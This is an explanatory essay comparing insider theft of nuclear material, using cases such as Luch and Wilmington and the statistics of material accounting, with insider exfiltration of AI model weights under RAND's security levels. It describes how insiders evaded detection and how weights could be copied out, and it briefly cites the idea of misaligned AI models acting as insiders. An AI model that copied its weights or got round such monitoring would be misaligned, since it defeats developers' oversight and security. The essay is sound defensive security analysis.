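# Insider theft of AI model weights and the lessons of nuclear material diversion

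## Fissile material, model weights and the insider problem

Nuclear material diversion is the removal of uranium or plutonium from its declared use by a state, a plant's operator or a single employee. Nuclear plants have tried for some sixty years to detect the employee, who already has a pass, knows the routines and can carry out a little at a time. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar risk with model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Unauthorized copying of weights out of the systems meant to hold them is usually called exfiltration, and an employee may be better placed to do it than any hacker.

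### Why fissile material is worth stealing

A material is fissile if slow neutrons can split its atomic nuclei. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can sustain a chain reaction under the right conditions. The fissile isotopes that matter most for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. (Isotopes are atoms of one element that differ only in their number of neutrons.) Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two behave nearly alike in chemical reactions, so enrichment plants must separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Modern plants spin uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, each of which slightly raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium with at least 20% uranium-235 is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapons usually use uranium enriched to about 90%.

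Plutonium barely exists in nature, so reactors have to make it. A uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron and decays in two steps to plutonium-239. The plutonium is left inside spent fuel so radioactive that operators must extract it by remote control behind thick concrete. Once separated, it is no longer protected by the fuel's intense radiation. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues note in a 2015 article drawn from their book *Unmaking the Bomb* that workers can handle separated plutonium fairly easily in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves built into its wall. A worker could therefore plausibly steal it.

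Making these materials is "the most difficult step in making nuclear weapons", according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2008*. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, devoted its largest share of resources and people to enriching uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. President Truman put the workforce at the height of construction at 125,000. The Hiroshima bomb was simple by comparison. It drove together pieces of HEU weighing about 60 kg in total. The Nagasaki bomb had a more difficult design but needed only about 6 kg of plutonium.

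A thief who steals fissile material doesn't need the plants that produce it, and the amount needed for a bomb is small compared with world stocks. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009, updated 2024) puts those stocks at 1,250 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium. The uranium in the Hiroshima bomb is equal to roughly one part in twenty thousand of the highly enriched uranium.

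The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, uses the "significant quantity" to judge how much missing material should worry an inspector. Its 2022 safeguards glossary defines this as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. The figure is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of contained uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium (HEU), and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20%. The plutonium and HEU figures allow for material wasted in conversion and manufacturing.

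A bomb can be made with less than the IAEA's significant quantity, though people often take that figure for the minimum. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses a threshold of 4 kg of plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, and that the Nagasaki bomb contained less than 8 kg. The IAEA's threshold is partly a matter of budget, since adopting the lower figure would require the agency to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes it as arguably short of money already.

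The glossary also estimates how long it takes to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon, assuming the workshops are ready. It takes seven to ten days from plutonium or HEU metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds, and one to three months from spent fuel. A detection system that takes a year to report a diversion may therefore be accurate but too late to help. A diversion can be abrupt, with a whole significant quantity taken at once, or protracted, with many small removals adding up to that quantity between two stocktakings. Plants look for small removals largely by comparing their records with their measurements, and they call the difference "material unaccounted for".

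The IAEA's figures concern states that divert nuclear material. Each state is responsible for protecting its own material from theft, and the Union of Concerned Scientists notes that the agency has no legal authority over that protection. National regulators and the plants are responsible for guarding against dishonest employees.

### What model weights are and where they sit

A large language model produces text by running its input through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the output. For the largest models, training takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of data, and the resulting weights are stored in one set of files. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million for training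 OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

According to RAND, a thief who has the weights also needs the model's architecture (the plan of how the weights fit together) and computing power to run it. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights themselves. Running the model was estimated in 2024 to cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and can train it further for other purposes. A bomb-maker spends weeks converting oxide to metal, but the thief is delayed only by the time it takes to find the machines, which a state or a rival company may already own.

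The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes. A model with a trillion weights stored at two bytes each fills two terabytes, which fits on a hand-sized drive and could be sent over a ten-gigabit network line in under half an hour. RAND counts the size of the files as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to notice or block. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* calls copying the weights "trivial for someone with unthrottled access". These claims can both be true, because size protects the weights only where something limits how fast data can leave. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

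Weights are also stored in many places. During training they are spread over the memory of many chips, and engineers save copies at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work. Machines that answer customers' questions need copies, researchers load others for experiments, and there are backups. RAND sorts the settings into five: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installations on another organisation's premises. A complete copy in a forgotten backup is as useful to a thief as the best-guarded file. RAND's list of 38 ways to attack a model's weights includes targeting less secure extra copies.

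Still, weights are easier to confine than ideas. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, consider the techniques and design know-how behind AI models. This knowledge is held in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and it can leak in a conversation, whereas nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. In this respect weights are more like plutonium than the design of a bomb, because they are a definite object in a limited number of places and a thief has to get them out.

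### The employee who steals

An insider is a person with authorised access who misuses it. The official US definition, quoted in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), is wider and covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". (The paper argues that AI models working inside government agencies can also be insiders if their goals depart from what their developers intended.) People who steal uranium or weights generally know what they are doing, but they do not always want to do it, and their reasons affect what a detection system could pick up.

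Some insiders act alone, as Leonid Smirnov did when he took 1.5 kg of 90% enriched uranium from a Russian plant at Podolsk in 1992. He was a trusted, long-serving employee. A lone thief may have no accomplice to inform on him and no foreign contact for a counterintelligence service to notice. Other insiders work for somebody outside. RAND's list of attacks includes bribes and "candidate placement", in which the outsider gets an agent hired. A recruited insider has help that the lone thief lacks, perhaps including the computers to run a stolen model, but meetings and payments can leave traces.

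Coercion is even harder to foresee. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) describes the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves seized the families of two managers and stole £26 million. Checking the managers' characters would not have helped. Prosecutors later charged one of them with taking part willingly and with a sham kidnapping, but he was acquitted. Investigators may struggle to tell a coerced insider from a recruited one even after the theft.

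Bunn and Sagan's central finding is that insiders committed, or helped with, every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, someone took loose material, such as powder, and nobody noticed it was missing. Bunn and Sagan see every reason to think that insiders committed these thefts too. The inference is reasonable, since an outsider would have had to get in, find the material and get out without leaving a sign. But the finding covers only thefts that came to light, and it does not show how often nuclear workers steal. Insiders may also account for so many of the known thefts partly because fences and guards keep outsiders out.

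Insiders also commit a large fraction of thefts from heavily guarded non-nuclear sites. In one database that Bunn and Sagan cite, guards committed 41% of these insider thefts. An AI company might conclude that it should monitor its security engineers and system administrators too.

The small number of known cases makes insiders harder to detect. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence for Insider Threat Mitigation* (2026) says that insiders at nuclear sites are hard to detect partly because data is scarce and partly because insiders are subtle and adapt. Bunn and Sagan add that nuclear operators routinely share reports of safety incidents across borders, but nothing comparable exists for security incidents.

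### Where insiders enter RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 study also introduced the scale that most discussions of weight security now use. Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are defined by the strongest kind of attacker that a system can probably stop. The table lists some of the measures that apply to employees.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Measures that bear on insiders |
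|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept on servers only; monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive actions; software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on output rate; occasional integrity tests of staff |
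| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

RAND's threat model includes insiders at SL3 but not at SL2, where RAND says they are one of the biggest remaining risks. This gap matters in practice because companies have used the scale to state their plans. Nevo (2025), the RAND study's lead author, observed in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that would substantially increase somebody's ability to cause mass casualties.

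RAND based the security levels on expert judgement. It interviewed 32 experts, two of whom specialised in insider threats, and loosely averaged their opinions. The experts agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk but disagreed about the most obvious remedy, letting fewer people near the weights. Some held that a company cannot secure its weights unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, the highest level. No one has tested whether a company at SL3 catches a disgruntled employee more often than a company at SL2, or at least RAND reports no such test.

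### Who has compared AI security with nuclear security

The fullest comparison comes from a second RAND team. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied US compliance regimes, the rules and checks that a regulator or industry body uses to get firms to adopt security standards. They count seven, although their overview lists eight. One governs nuclear power plants, and the others cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, medical records, payment cards, cloud services and government contractors.

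If a reactor or a chemical works fails, much of the damage falls on people outside the company, so the company left to itself may spend too little on prevention. Mitch and colleagues ask whether the same is true of AI developers. They say a regulator would need authority and expertise, clear requirements, ways to verify compliance, and penalties. They also report that when US officials audited health-care providers and defence contractors that had been vouching for their own security, they found widespread failures. An AI company's assurance that it controls insiders' access to its weights is therefore weak evidence on its own.

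The study was not meant to show which rules catch thieves, and it does not. According to the study, too little public data exists to tell which regimes produce the best security. Its nuclear example also fits theft poorly. American power reactors burn low-enriched uranium, and operators store the spent fuel without extracting its plutonium, so, as Feiveson and colleagues point out, weapon-usable material is nowhere easily accessible in that system. A plant that processes highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, where the theft of a few kilograms would matter, is a closer parallel to a company guarding its weights.

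Nevo cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, as a precedent for screening AI staff more closely than employment law normally allows. He also proposes highly secure data centres that the government would own and run with private partners, much as the Department of Energy runs its national laboratories. AI Frontiers describes an "AI Manhattan Project" housed in fortress-like buildings.

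These proposals take regulation, screening and architecture from the nuclear example, but make little use of what nuclear plants learned about detecting theft by their own employees. Some of that experience may not transfer, because a plant's accountants look for missing material, and a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. Other safeguards, such as having a second person in the room or searching people at the gate, do not depend on anything going missing. Which nuclear methods of detecting a dishonest employee also work for something the employee can copy?

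## Known thefts of nuclear material by insiders

Governments have made little effort to interview the people they catch stealing nuclear material. *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS* (Potter and Sokova, 2002), a review of cases from the former Soviet Union, found that enterprising journalists had conducted most of the existing interviews. The American television series Frontline interviewed Leonid Smirnov, the engineer who stole uranium at Podolsk in 1992, for its 1996 piece *Yuri Smirnov*, whose title gets his first name wrong. His account is valuable because he kept the plant's uranium records himself and explains why they didn't reveal his theft.

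### The Luch theft

Smirnov worked at the Luch Scientific Production Association, a state institute about 40 km from Moscow that did research on experimental reactors. Hobbs and Moran (2015), in *Insider Threats*, a handbook of cases for people who teach nuclear security, describe his job as weighing 90% enriched uranium, recording it and handing it out to research teams. They say he had worked at the institute for more than 25 years, but also that he joined in the mid-1970s. Both can't be right, but he had clearly worked there a long time. He said he had never taken even a bolt from the institute before the theft.

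In 1992 Russia's economic reforms destroyed the value of the thief's pay. Prices pulled further ahead of salaries every week, he had no savings, and he knew nobody in the trading businesses that other people relied on for income. Then he read a newspaper article about some people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and he remembered the figure. He wanted to replace a 40-year-old refrigerator and a 30-year-old gas stove and to do up his flat, and he thought the most he could make was $500, about two years' salary. He had no buyer and planned to find one by walking around Moscow and dropping hints at the offices of likely firms. He later called the theft a "psychological exit" from the stress, because having something in reserve made life feel bearable.

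A laboratory that processes uranium always loses some of it in spills, residues and waste water. Luch accepted a loss of about 3%, a limit that Camp, in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, calls unusually high. Smirnov worked neatly enough to lose less than the limit allowed, and he kept about 1% a month for himself. Since he did both the weighing and the bookkeeping, there was apparently no independent record to check his figures against. He filled sample vials, each holding about 60 grams, while his colleagues were out smoking, and took one or two home at a time. Hobbs and Moran estimate that he did this 25 to 30 times in three and a half months. Investigators put the total stolen at 1,538 grams.

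These numbers give a rough idea of how much uranium could have gone missing unnoticed. If, as Smirnov said, he took 1% of the uranium he handled, he handled about 44 kg a month, and the 3% allowance came to about 1.3 kg a month. At that rate, Luch could have written off a significant quantity, the IAEA's benchmark for one bomb, in under two years without exceeding its own limit. Much of that would have been real waste, and Smirnov himself took about one-eighteenth of a significant quantity. Camp, who works at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, instead reads the 1% as the share of the plant's whole stock that Smirnov stole. Camp also notes that the IAEA advises plants to set loss limits by the amount needed for a weapon, and suggests much lower limits where theft is the concern.

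When the interviewer asked about close calls, Smirnov said there hadn't been any, "because who would suspect me?" Luch was an elite plant where whole families worked, and the idea of stealing from it didn't occur to people. A worker might pilfer from a bakery or a candy factory, he said, but you couldn't simply sell uranium. Guards did not search bags, and the exits had no radiation detectors. Bunn and Sagan blame organisational and cognitive biases for managers' tendency to play down insider threats, and Smirnov's colleagues seem to have overlooked the risk in the same way. Even a more suspicious colleague would have had little evidence, because Smirnov worked alone, told no one, not even his relatives, and had no unexplained money, since he had sold nothing.

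Smirnov stopped stealing uranium because he had passed the 1,200 grams in the article and his nerves were giving out. On 9 October 1992 he set off for Moscow, where he planned to leave the uranium in a luggage locker while he looked for a buyer. At Podolsk station he greeted some neighbours who were wanted for stealing storage batteries from the factory where they worked, and the police detained all four men. At the police station, officers searched his bag and found containers wrapped in lead. Smirnov was afraid that they would open the containers and spill the powder, so he told them it was uranium, and they backed away.

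*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives a different account of the arrest, in which the police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment from Luch. The police were not looking for uranium in either account, and Camp says the institute had noticed nothing. A court gave Smirnov three years' probation, less than he had expected, and he later warned others against following his example. Most databases list the uranium's enrichment as 90%, but Potter and Sokova came across a report by an IAEA analyst that put it at 45%.

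### Other thefts in the former Soviet Union

Nine months after Smirnov's arrest, two sailors stole fuel rods containing 1.8 kg of 36% enriched uranium from Andreeva Guba, a naval base in Russia's far north-west. Frontline's *Andreeva Guba* describes a depot designed to repel an outside attack, with tight military control over travel to the area and a guard watching the alarms day and night. The military prosecutor who investigated the theft said that the guard's complicity was enough to make it possible. But the rods were large, distinct objects, and the authorities found them missing and suspected a guard. Security officers caught both sailors before the fuel left the Murmansk area. The sailors implicated two officers, but the court convicted only the sailors and sentenced them to four and five years.

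In November 1993 a naval officer stole about 4.5 kg of uranium fuel, enriched to 20%, from the Sevmorput shipyard in Murmansk. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Loose Nukes'*, his brother worked at the yard and had told him how poorly guarded the fuel was. The suspects kept it in a garage for months. *NIS Nuclear Smuggling Since 1995* (Ewell, 1998) reports that one suspect's brother eventually asked a co-worker to help find a customer, and the co-worker told the authorities. Two men went to prison for three and a half years.

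The fuel plant at Elektrostal, east of Moscow, appears repeatedly in the records. In March 1994 counterintelligence officers in St Petersburg arrested three men for trying to sell uranium that they kept in glass jars in a refrigerator. The Moscow Times' *Petersburg Arrests 3 for Trying to Sell Uranium* quotes a prosecutor as saying that a plant worker named Shevelyov had stolen it in the spring of 1992 and sent his son to the city to sell it two years later. Officials at the time described it as 2 kg of reactor fuel unsuitable for weapons, but Russia's report to the IAEA gave 3.05 kg of 90% enriched uranium. Potter and Sokova could find no report of a prosecution, and they met Russian analysts and journalists who suspected that officials had invented or altered the case to have something to report. Outright invention seems unlikely, since three Russian agencies had described the arrests to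 reporters in some detail, but it is hard to be confident about what was in the jars.

A metalworker at the same plant, Vladimir Luzgachev, smuggled out 1.7 kg of 21% enriched uranium in a bag of apples in 1994, according to the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom. The security service caught him in a sting about 13 months later. In May 2000 the authorities detained an Elektrostal resident who was trying to sell another 3.7 kg of uranium of the same enrichment. Russia's nuclear regulator named three sites as possible sources, so evidently no site's records clearly showed that the uranium was missing. Two years later the head of the regulator said that losses were most often connected with the fuel plants at Elektrostal and Novosibirsk, and involved grams of weapons-grade uranium or kilograms of ordinary uranium, according to the environmental group Bellona (2002).

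Little is known about the theft in the Prague case. In December 1994, an anonymous tip led Czech police to a parked car containing 2.7 kg of uranium enriched to 87.7%. The GAO says the sellers, who included a former worker at a Russian nuclear institute, had brought the uranium in by train and hidden it for about six months while they tried to sell it. It probably came from the Institute of Physics and Power Engineering at Obninsk, a large Russian reactor research centre, but Potter and Sokova list the origin as unconfirmed and the date of the theft as unknown.

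### Three matching containers

In May 1999, a border guard at Ruse, Bulgaria, searched a suspicious driver's car and found a few grams of highly enriched uranium in a lead container. Police seized similar containers in Paris in July 2001 and in Chisinau, Moldova, in June 2011. The Center for Public Integrity reports that American and French scientists traced all three to the same stockpile. Officials believe the uranium came from Mayak, the plant in the Urals that made material for Russia's first warheads. American scientists dated the Bulgarian uranium to within a month of 30 October 1993. It was in a glass ampoule of the kind Russian plants use to preserve samples from production runs, and a plant might have dozens of these on its shelves.

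The three containers each held at most about 10 grams of uranium. Western officials worry because the people holding it said each time that it was part of a larger cache. Five current or former American officials told the Center that the intelligence agencies now share the view that thieves took enough for a bomb years ago and have been looking for a buyer ever since. The evidence that the samples had a common origin is much better than the evidence that the cache exists. Sellers of contraband have good reason to exaggerate their stock, and someone who stole a few laboratory samples could have supplied all three containers.

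Prosecutors in the three countries have charged seven people, all of whom officials describe as low-level members of the ring. Investigators have never identified the thief. Russia has not acknowledged that any of this uranium is missing. A Moscow institute that analysed part of the Bulgarian sample, at American expense, confirmed the measurements but would not accept them as evidence that the uranium came from the former Soviet Union.

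### The Wilmington theft and extortion

The best American example is David Learned Dale's theft of low-enriched uranium, which cannot fuel a bomb. Dale was a temporary contractor in a laboratory at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. On the night of Friday 26 January 1979, he returned after his day shift, got past the gate with a driving licence that resembled a staff badge, and left before midnight with two five-gallon cans of the uranium powder. On Monday morning, the general manager found a letter and a sample of the powder at his office door. The writer demanded $100,000 and gave the cans' serial numbers. He threatened to send samples to newspapers, senators and anti-nuclear groups if the company refused, and later to scatter the powder in a city.

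FBI agents compared the handwriting with notes that employees had sent to management, and arrested Dale on 1 February. He confessed and directed them to the cans in a field three miles from the plant. Hobbs and Moran describe his motive as purely financial, although his brother said he was depressed because the job was about to end. He received a 15-year sentence. The company shut the plant for two days to search for the cans, at a reported cost of $1 million.

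It is unclear whether the plant's records or the letter revealed the theft first. Hendry (1980), writing on General Electric's behalf in *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident*, said that the company had detected the loss and begun an investigation before its managers received the letter. The Texas Observer (1981) also credited a fairly simple computer tracking system with uncovering the theft, hours before the extortion attempt. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Circular No. 79-08, Attempted Extortion* (1979) states that the accounting system "identified the missing containers", but its chronology starts with the manager finding the letter and then confirming that the cans were not in their places. These accounts are compatible if staff were already looking for two cans when the manager, unaware of this, arrived at work. Hendry had his employer's reputation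 to defend. Even if he is right, the records alerted the company only a few hours earlier, and it was Dale's letter that showed the cans had been stolen rather than mislaid.

### What brought the thefts to light

Stocktaking did reveal some losses. In 1993 a routine count at the Ignalina nuclear power station in Lithuania showed that a 280 kg fuel assembly was missing. Thieves had taken it the year before, and pieces of it kept surfacing until 1997, when one of the thieves, a former guard, turned himself in. At Sukhumi in Georgia, fighting kept inspectors away from a physics institute for years. Russian inspectors returned in 1997, compared the abandoned store with a 1992 inventory, and found that up to 2 kg of 90% enriched uranium was missing. The amount is disputed, because an official of the institute later cited a figure of 655 grams, then acknowledged that the whole site might have held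 2 kg or more. Nobody knows who took the uranium, so the thief may not have been an insider.

The table lists the main cases. For many of them, the accounts by Ewell and by Potter and Sokova describe how police recovered the material but not whether the plant had already noticed it was missing. The last column therefore gives the earliest event in the published accounts that revealed the theft.

| Theft | Amount | Thief's job | Time before discovery | What revealed it |
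|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington, 1979 | Two cans of low-enriched uranium powder, about 66 kg with the cans | Temporary laboratory contractor | Under three days | Company tracking system or extortion letter |
| Luch, 1992 | 1.5 kg of 90% HEU | Engineer who weighed and recorded the uranium | About five months from the first removal | Chance arrest |
| Ignalina, 1992 | One 280 kg fuel assembly | Guard, with others | Until 1993 | Routine inventory |
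| Elektrostal (offered in St Petersburg), 1992 | 2 to 3 kg, enrichment disputed | Plant worker | About two years | Arrest of the sellers |
| Andreeva Guba, 1993 | 1.8 kg of 36% HEU | Two sailors, one of them a guard | Same day, by the published dates | Fuel rods found missing |
| Sevmorput, 1993 | 4.5 kg of 20% HEU | Naval officer, helped by a shipyard worker | About seven months | Co-worker's tip |
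| Elektrostal, 1994 | 1.7 kg of 21% HEU | Metalworker | About 13 months | Sting operation |
| Prague seizure, 1994 | 2.7 kg of 87.7% HEU | Unknown | At least six months | Anonymous tip |
| Sukhumi, between 1992 and 1997 | Up to 2 kg of 90% HEU | Unknown | Up to five years | Inspectors' check against an old inventory |
| Bulgaria, Paris and Moldova seizures, 1999 to 2011 | Grams of HEU | Unknown | Unknown, possibly over five years | Border search, tip and police operation |

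In three of the ten rows (Ignalina, Andreeva Guba and Sukhumi), somebody noticed that material was missing before a seller or the police brought the theft to light. Wilmington is a fourth if Hendry is right. The missing items were a fuel assembly, some rods, two numbered cans and an institute's entire recorded stock, and losses like these can be noticed without precise measurement. Neither Ewell nor Potter and Sokova record a case in which accountants caught an employee taking small amounts of powder by measuring a plant's stock and comparing it with the books. At Luch, where an employee did steal this way, the accounts did not reveal the theft.

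American cases from the 1960s and 1970s fit the same pattern, though most of the material was of little use to a bomb-maker. *Response to Recommendation from the OIA/OGC "Inquiry into the Testimony"* (Smith, 1978) reviewed 51 alleged thefts and other incidents for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It dismissed 44 of them because they were rumours or swindles, involved trivial amounts, or did not involve the kinds of material that the agency controls most closely. In 1968, an inspector at the National Lead Company in New York left two wrapped fuel plates on his desk on a Friday and found them gone on Monday. The plates held 53 grams of uranium-235, and the FBI never found them or a suspect. In 1969, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noticed that it had lost 20 grams of highly enriched uranium, which reappeared on a professor's desk after police questioned a suspect. Two drums of raw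 uranium concentrate from a Wyoming mill were first recorded missing in 1970, on the day that the FBI seized their contents from a bookshop in Salt Lake City.

A gap in the accounting records may not be the result of theft. In 2001 an official of Russia's nuclear regulator described a recent loss of nuclear material that his agency had put in its most serious category. A plant had received an amount that differed from the figure on the sender's shipping document. Potter and Sokova list three possible explanations: someone stole the difference in transit, someone stole it at the sending plant and forged the document, or someone made a clerical error.

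A detector at the door avoids this ambiguity. In 2009 a technician at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico tried to leave a plutonium building with a piece of gold solder worth about $2,000. The gold was contaminated with plutonium and set off a monitor at the exit. Luch had no such monitor. This kind of check has an obvious counterpart for model weights, because it detects something leaving and does not require anything to be missing.

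### What the case lists leave out

Nearly all of these thieves failed, and their cases are known because of how they failed. Potter and Sokova found that most of the cases from 1992 to 1995 involved an employee who acted alone out of desperate need and had no idea how to sell what he had taken. Most of the buyers were undercover police or intelligence agents. A thief who already had a customer would not have needed to approach strangers or confide in a brother's colleague, so he would have been much less likely to appear in the table. The same is true of someone who steals model weights at the request of a company or government.

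Ewell looked for signs of more capable thieves in cases that involved less dangerous material. At Mayak, the director of an isotope factory had his staff falsify customs papers for at least two years. The scheme came out only because one shipment went through St Petersburg, where more experienced inspectors noticed that its radiation did not match the documents. In Kazakhstan, a former employee of the Ulba metallurgy plant recruited mid-level staff to divert low-enriched uranium and other metals, and the authorities arrested 18 people over thefts that included 146 kg of the uranium. These cases show that staff at nuclear plants could organise a theft and that a manager could arrange false records, though they do not prove that anyone stole bomb material in the same way.

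The most alarming report of a conspiracy is also one of the least well supported. In December 1998 a security service general announced that his officers had stopped a group of workers in Chelyabinsk province from stealing 18.5 kg of nuclear material. An official later confirmed that it was highly enriched uranium. No news of a trial followed. Some Russian researchers suspected the local branch of inventing the plot to impress Moscow, because the announcement came days before the secret services' annual holiday. Some American government analysts still took the report seriously.

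The official totals also disagree. The IAEA's database for 1993 to 2001 listed a total of 8.73 kg of stolen and recovered uranium and plutonium, while a database at Stanford University listed over 40 kg. Russian officials at various times denied that any weapons-usable material had gone missing, reported 23 attempted thefts of nuclear material over a decade, and reported 52 thefts. In 2005 the US National Intelligence Council judged it "highly unlikely" that Russia had recovered all the material reportedly stolen.

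Most of the known cases also come from one country during a few years when inflation ruined the workers, some plants did not pay their guards, and some kept their uranium accounts in handwritten ledgers. American aid to improve security and accounting reached 53 sites in 1998, up from nine in 1994, and Potter and Sokova found no confirmed smuggling of bomb material from the region between mid-1995 and 1998, with the possible exception of Sukhumi. Better security may well be the reason. But a 1994 sting, in which smugglers flew plutonium from Moscow to Munich on a passenger plane, led to a scandal in Germany, and Ewell thought the scandal had made Western intelligence services less willing to run such operations. With fewer fake buyers, the police would have caught fewer sellers even if employees were stealing as much as before.

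Operators have their own reasons for not disclosing insider cases, such as embarrassment and the loss of public confidence. In *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, Camp and Williams contrast the few publicly known nuclear insider cases with more than 150 cases of espionage in the United States since 1947, and suggest that nuclear plants study the espionage cases.

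The lists may also understate how often accounting detects theft. When a plant's inventory is short and there is no suspect, its managers usually record an inventory difference, not a theft. Smith's review left out such differences, except for large ones in the 1960s at two plants, NUMEC in Pennsylvania and Nuclear Fuel Services in Tennessee. Some of the differences that plants attributed to measurement error may have been thefts that showed up in the accounts but that nobody recognised.

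## The statistics of missing material

A plant can't count uranium powder or plutonium solution, so it has to weigh and analyse them. *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), the handbook for an accounting program from Sandia National Laboratories, states that counting is the only completely accurate kind of measurement. A storekeeper who counts 19 fuel rods where there should be 20 knows one is missing, but an accountant whose powder comes out 50 grams short doesn't know whether anyone took it, and has to work out how often instrument error alone would produce a shortfall that large.

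### The material balance

Accountants draw a boundary around a plant, or around one part of it, and record everything that crosses. At intervals they take stock of what is inside. For each period between stocktakings they calculate the material unaccounted for (MUF):

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The first three terms give the amount that should be present according to the books, counting measured waste as a shipment. The closing inventory is the amount staff actually find. In an example from an IAEA statistics manual (1982), a plant starts with 1,000 units of material, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should have 700 left. If staff find only 600, MUF is 100.

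Copying a file of model weights would change none of the four terms, but the statistics built on the equation apply to any fluctuating quantity that a theft would alter, such as the amount of data leaving a company's network.

With nuclear material, MUF is almost never zero, even when nobody has taken anything. To work out how much plutonium enters a reprocessing plant, for example, staff measure the volume of dissolved fuel in a tank, take a sample and determine its concentration. The volume reading is slightly off, the sample differs slightly from the rest of the tank, and the laboratory makes a small error. A theft would add to the discrepancy, but so do powder stuck inside the equipment, unmeasured waste and clerical mistakes.

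### Why some errors do not average out

Statisticians divide these errors into random and systematic errors. A random error changes with every measurement, so one can of powder may read a little high and the next a little low. A systematic error is the same for a whole series of measurements, as when a scale always reads 3 grams high. Shoman treats systematic error as a bias that stays constant until somebody recalibrates the instrument.

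The difference matters a great deal once the accountants add up many items. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the variance (the square of the standard deviation, which measures typical spread) for a sum of n measured items as

variance of the sum = n² × systematic variance + n × random variance

Suppose a store holds 100 cans of 1 kg each, and the random and systematic errors each have a standard deviation of 10 grams per can. The random errors partly cancel, so they come to only 100 grams over the whole store. The systematic error is the same for every can, so it adds up to 1,000 grams. According to the IAEA manual, "merely making more measurements will not help". If staff weighed each can four times and took the average, they would halve the random part to 50 grams, but the systematic part would still be 1,000 grams.

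Recalibration helps only up to a point. To correct a bias, staff estimate it by measuring a reference standard, and any error in that estimate carries over into everything they measure afterwards. According to the manual, laboratories may also have biases that change from one day or week to the next. A correction that was right on the day of calibration may therefore be wrong a month later.

Sigma-MUF is the standard deviation that measurement error alone would give to MUF. If the separate errors are independent, accountants calculate it by squaring their standard deviations, adding the squares and taking the square root. A standard deviation of 3 kg in the receipts and one of 4 kg in the shipments combine to 5 kg, not 7, because the errors sometimes cancel. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* also shows that if a badly calibrated instrument overstates the opening and closing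 inventories by the same percentage, and the two are of similar size, most of that bias disappears in the subtraction. A bias in the receipts remains unless the shipments have the same one. Sigma-MUF therefore grows roughly in proportion to throughput at a plant that handles far more material in a year than it holds at once.

### Setting the alarm

Without thefts, a plant's MUF would scatter around zero in a bell curve whose width is sigma-MUF. The bell shape is an assumption, which is plausible because MUF adds up many separate errors, but Annibal (1990), in *Statistical analysis and Kalman filtering applied to nuclear materials accountancy*, found little reliable plant data to confirm it. A rough plot of 100 balances from the fast-reactor reprocessing plant at Dounreay in Scotland fitted the curve reasonably well.

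The accountants choose a threshold and investigate if MUF exceeds it. With a threshold of 1.645 times sigma-MUF, measurement error sets off the alarm in 5% of periods when nothing is missing. That 5% is the false-alarm rate. If somebody has removed an amount M, the whole bell curve moves up by M, and more of it lies beyond the threshold. The share beyond the threshold is the detection probability. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, derive it in a form that, for a 5% false-alarm rate, becomes

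detection probability = Φ(M / sigma-MUF − 1.645)

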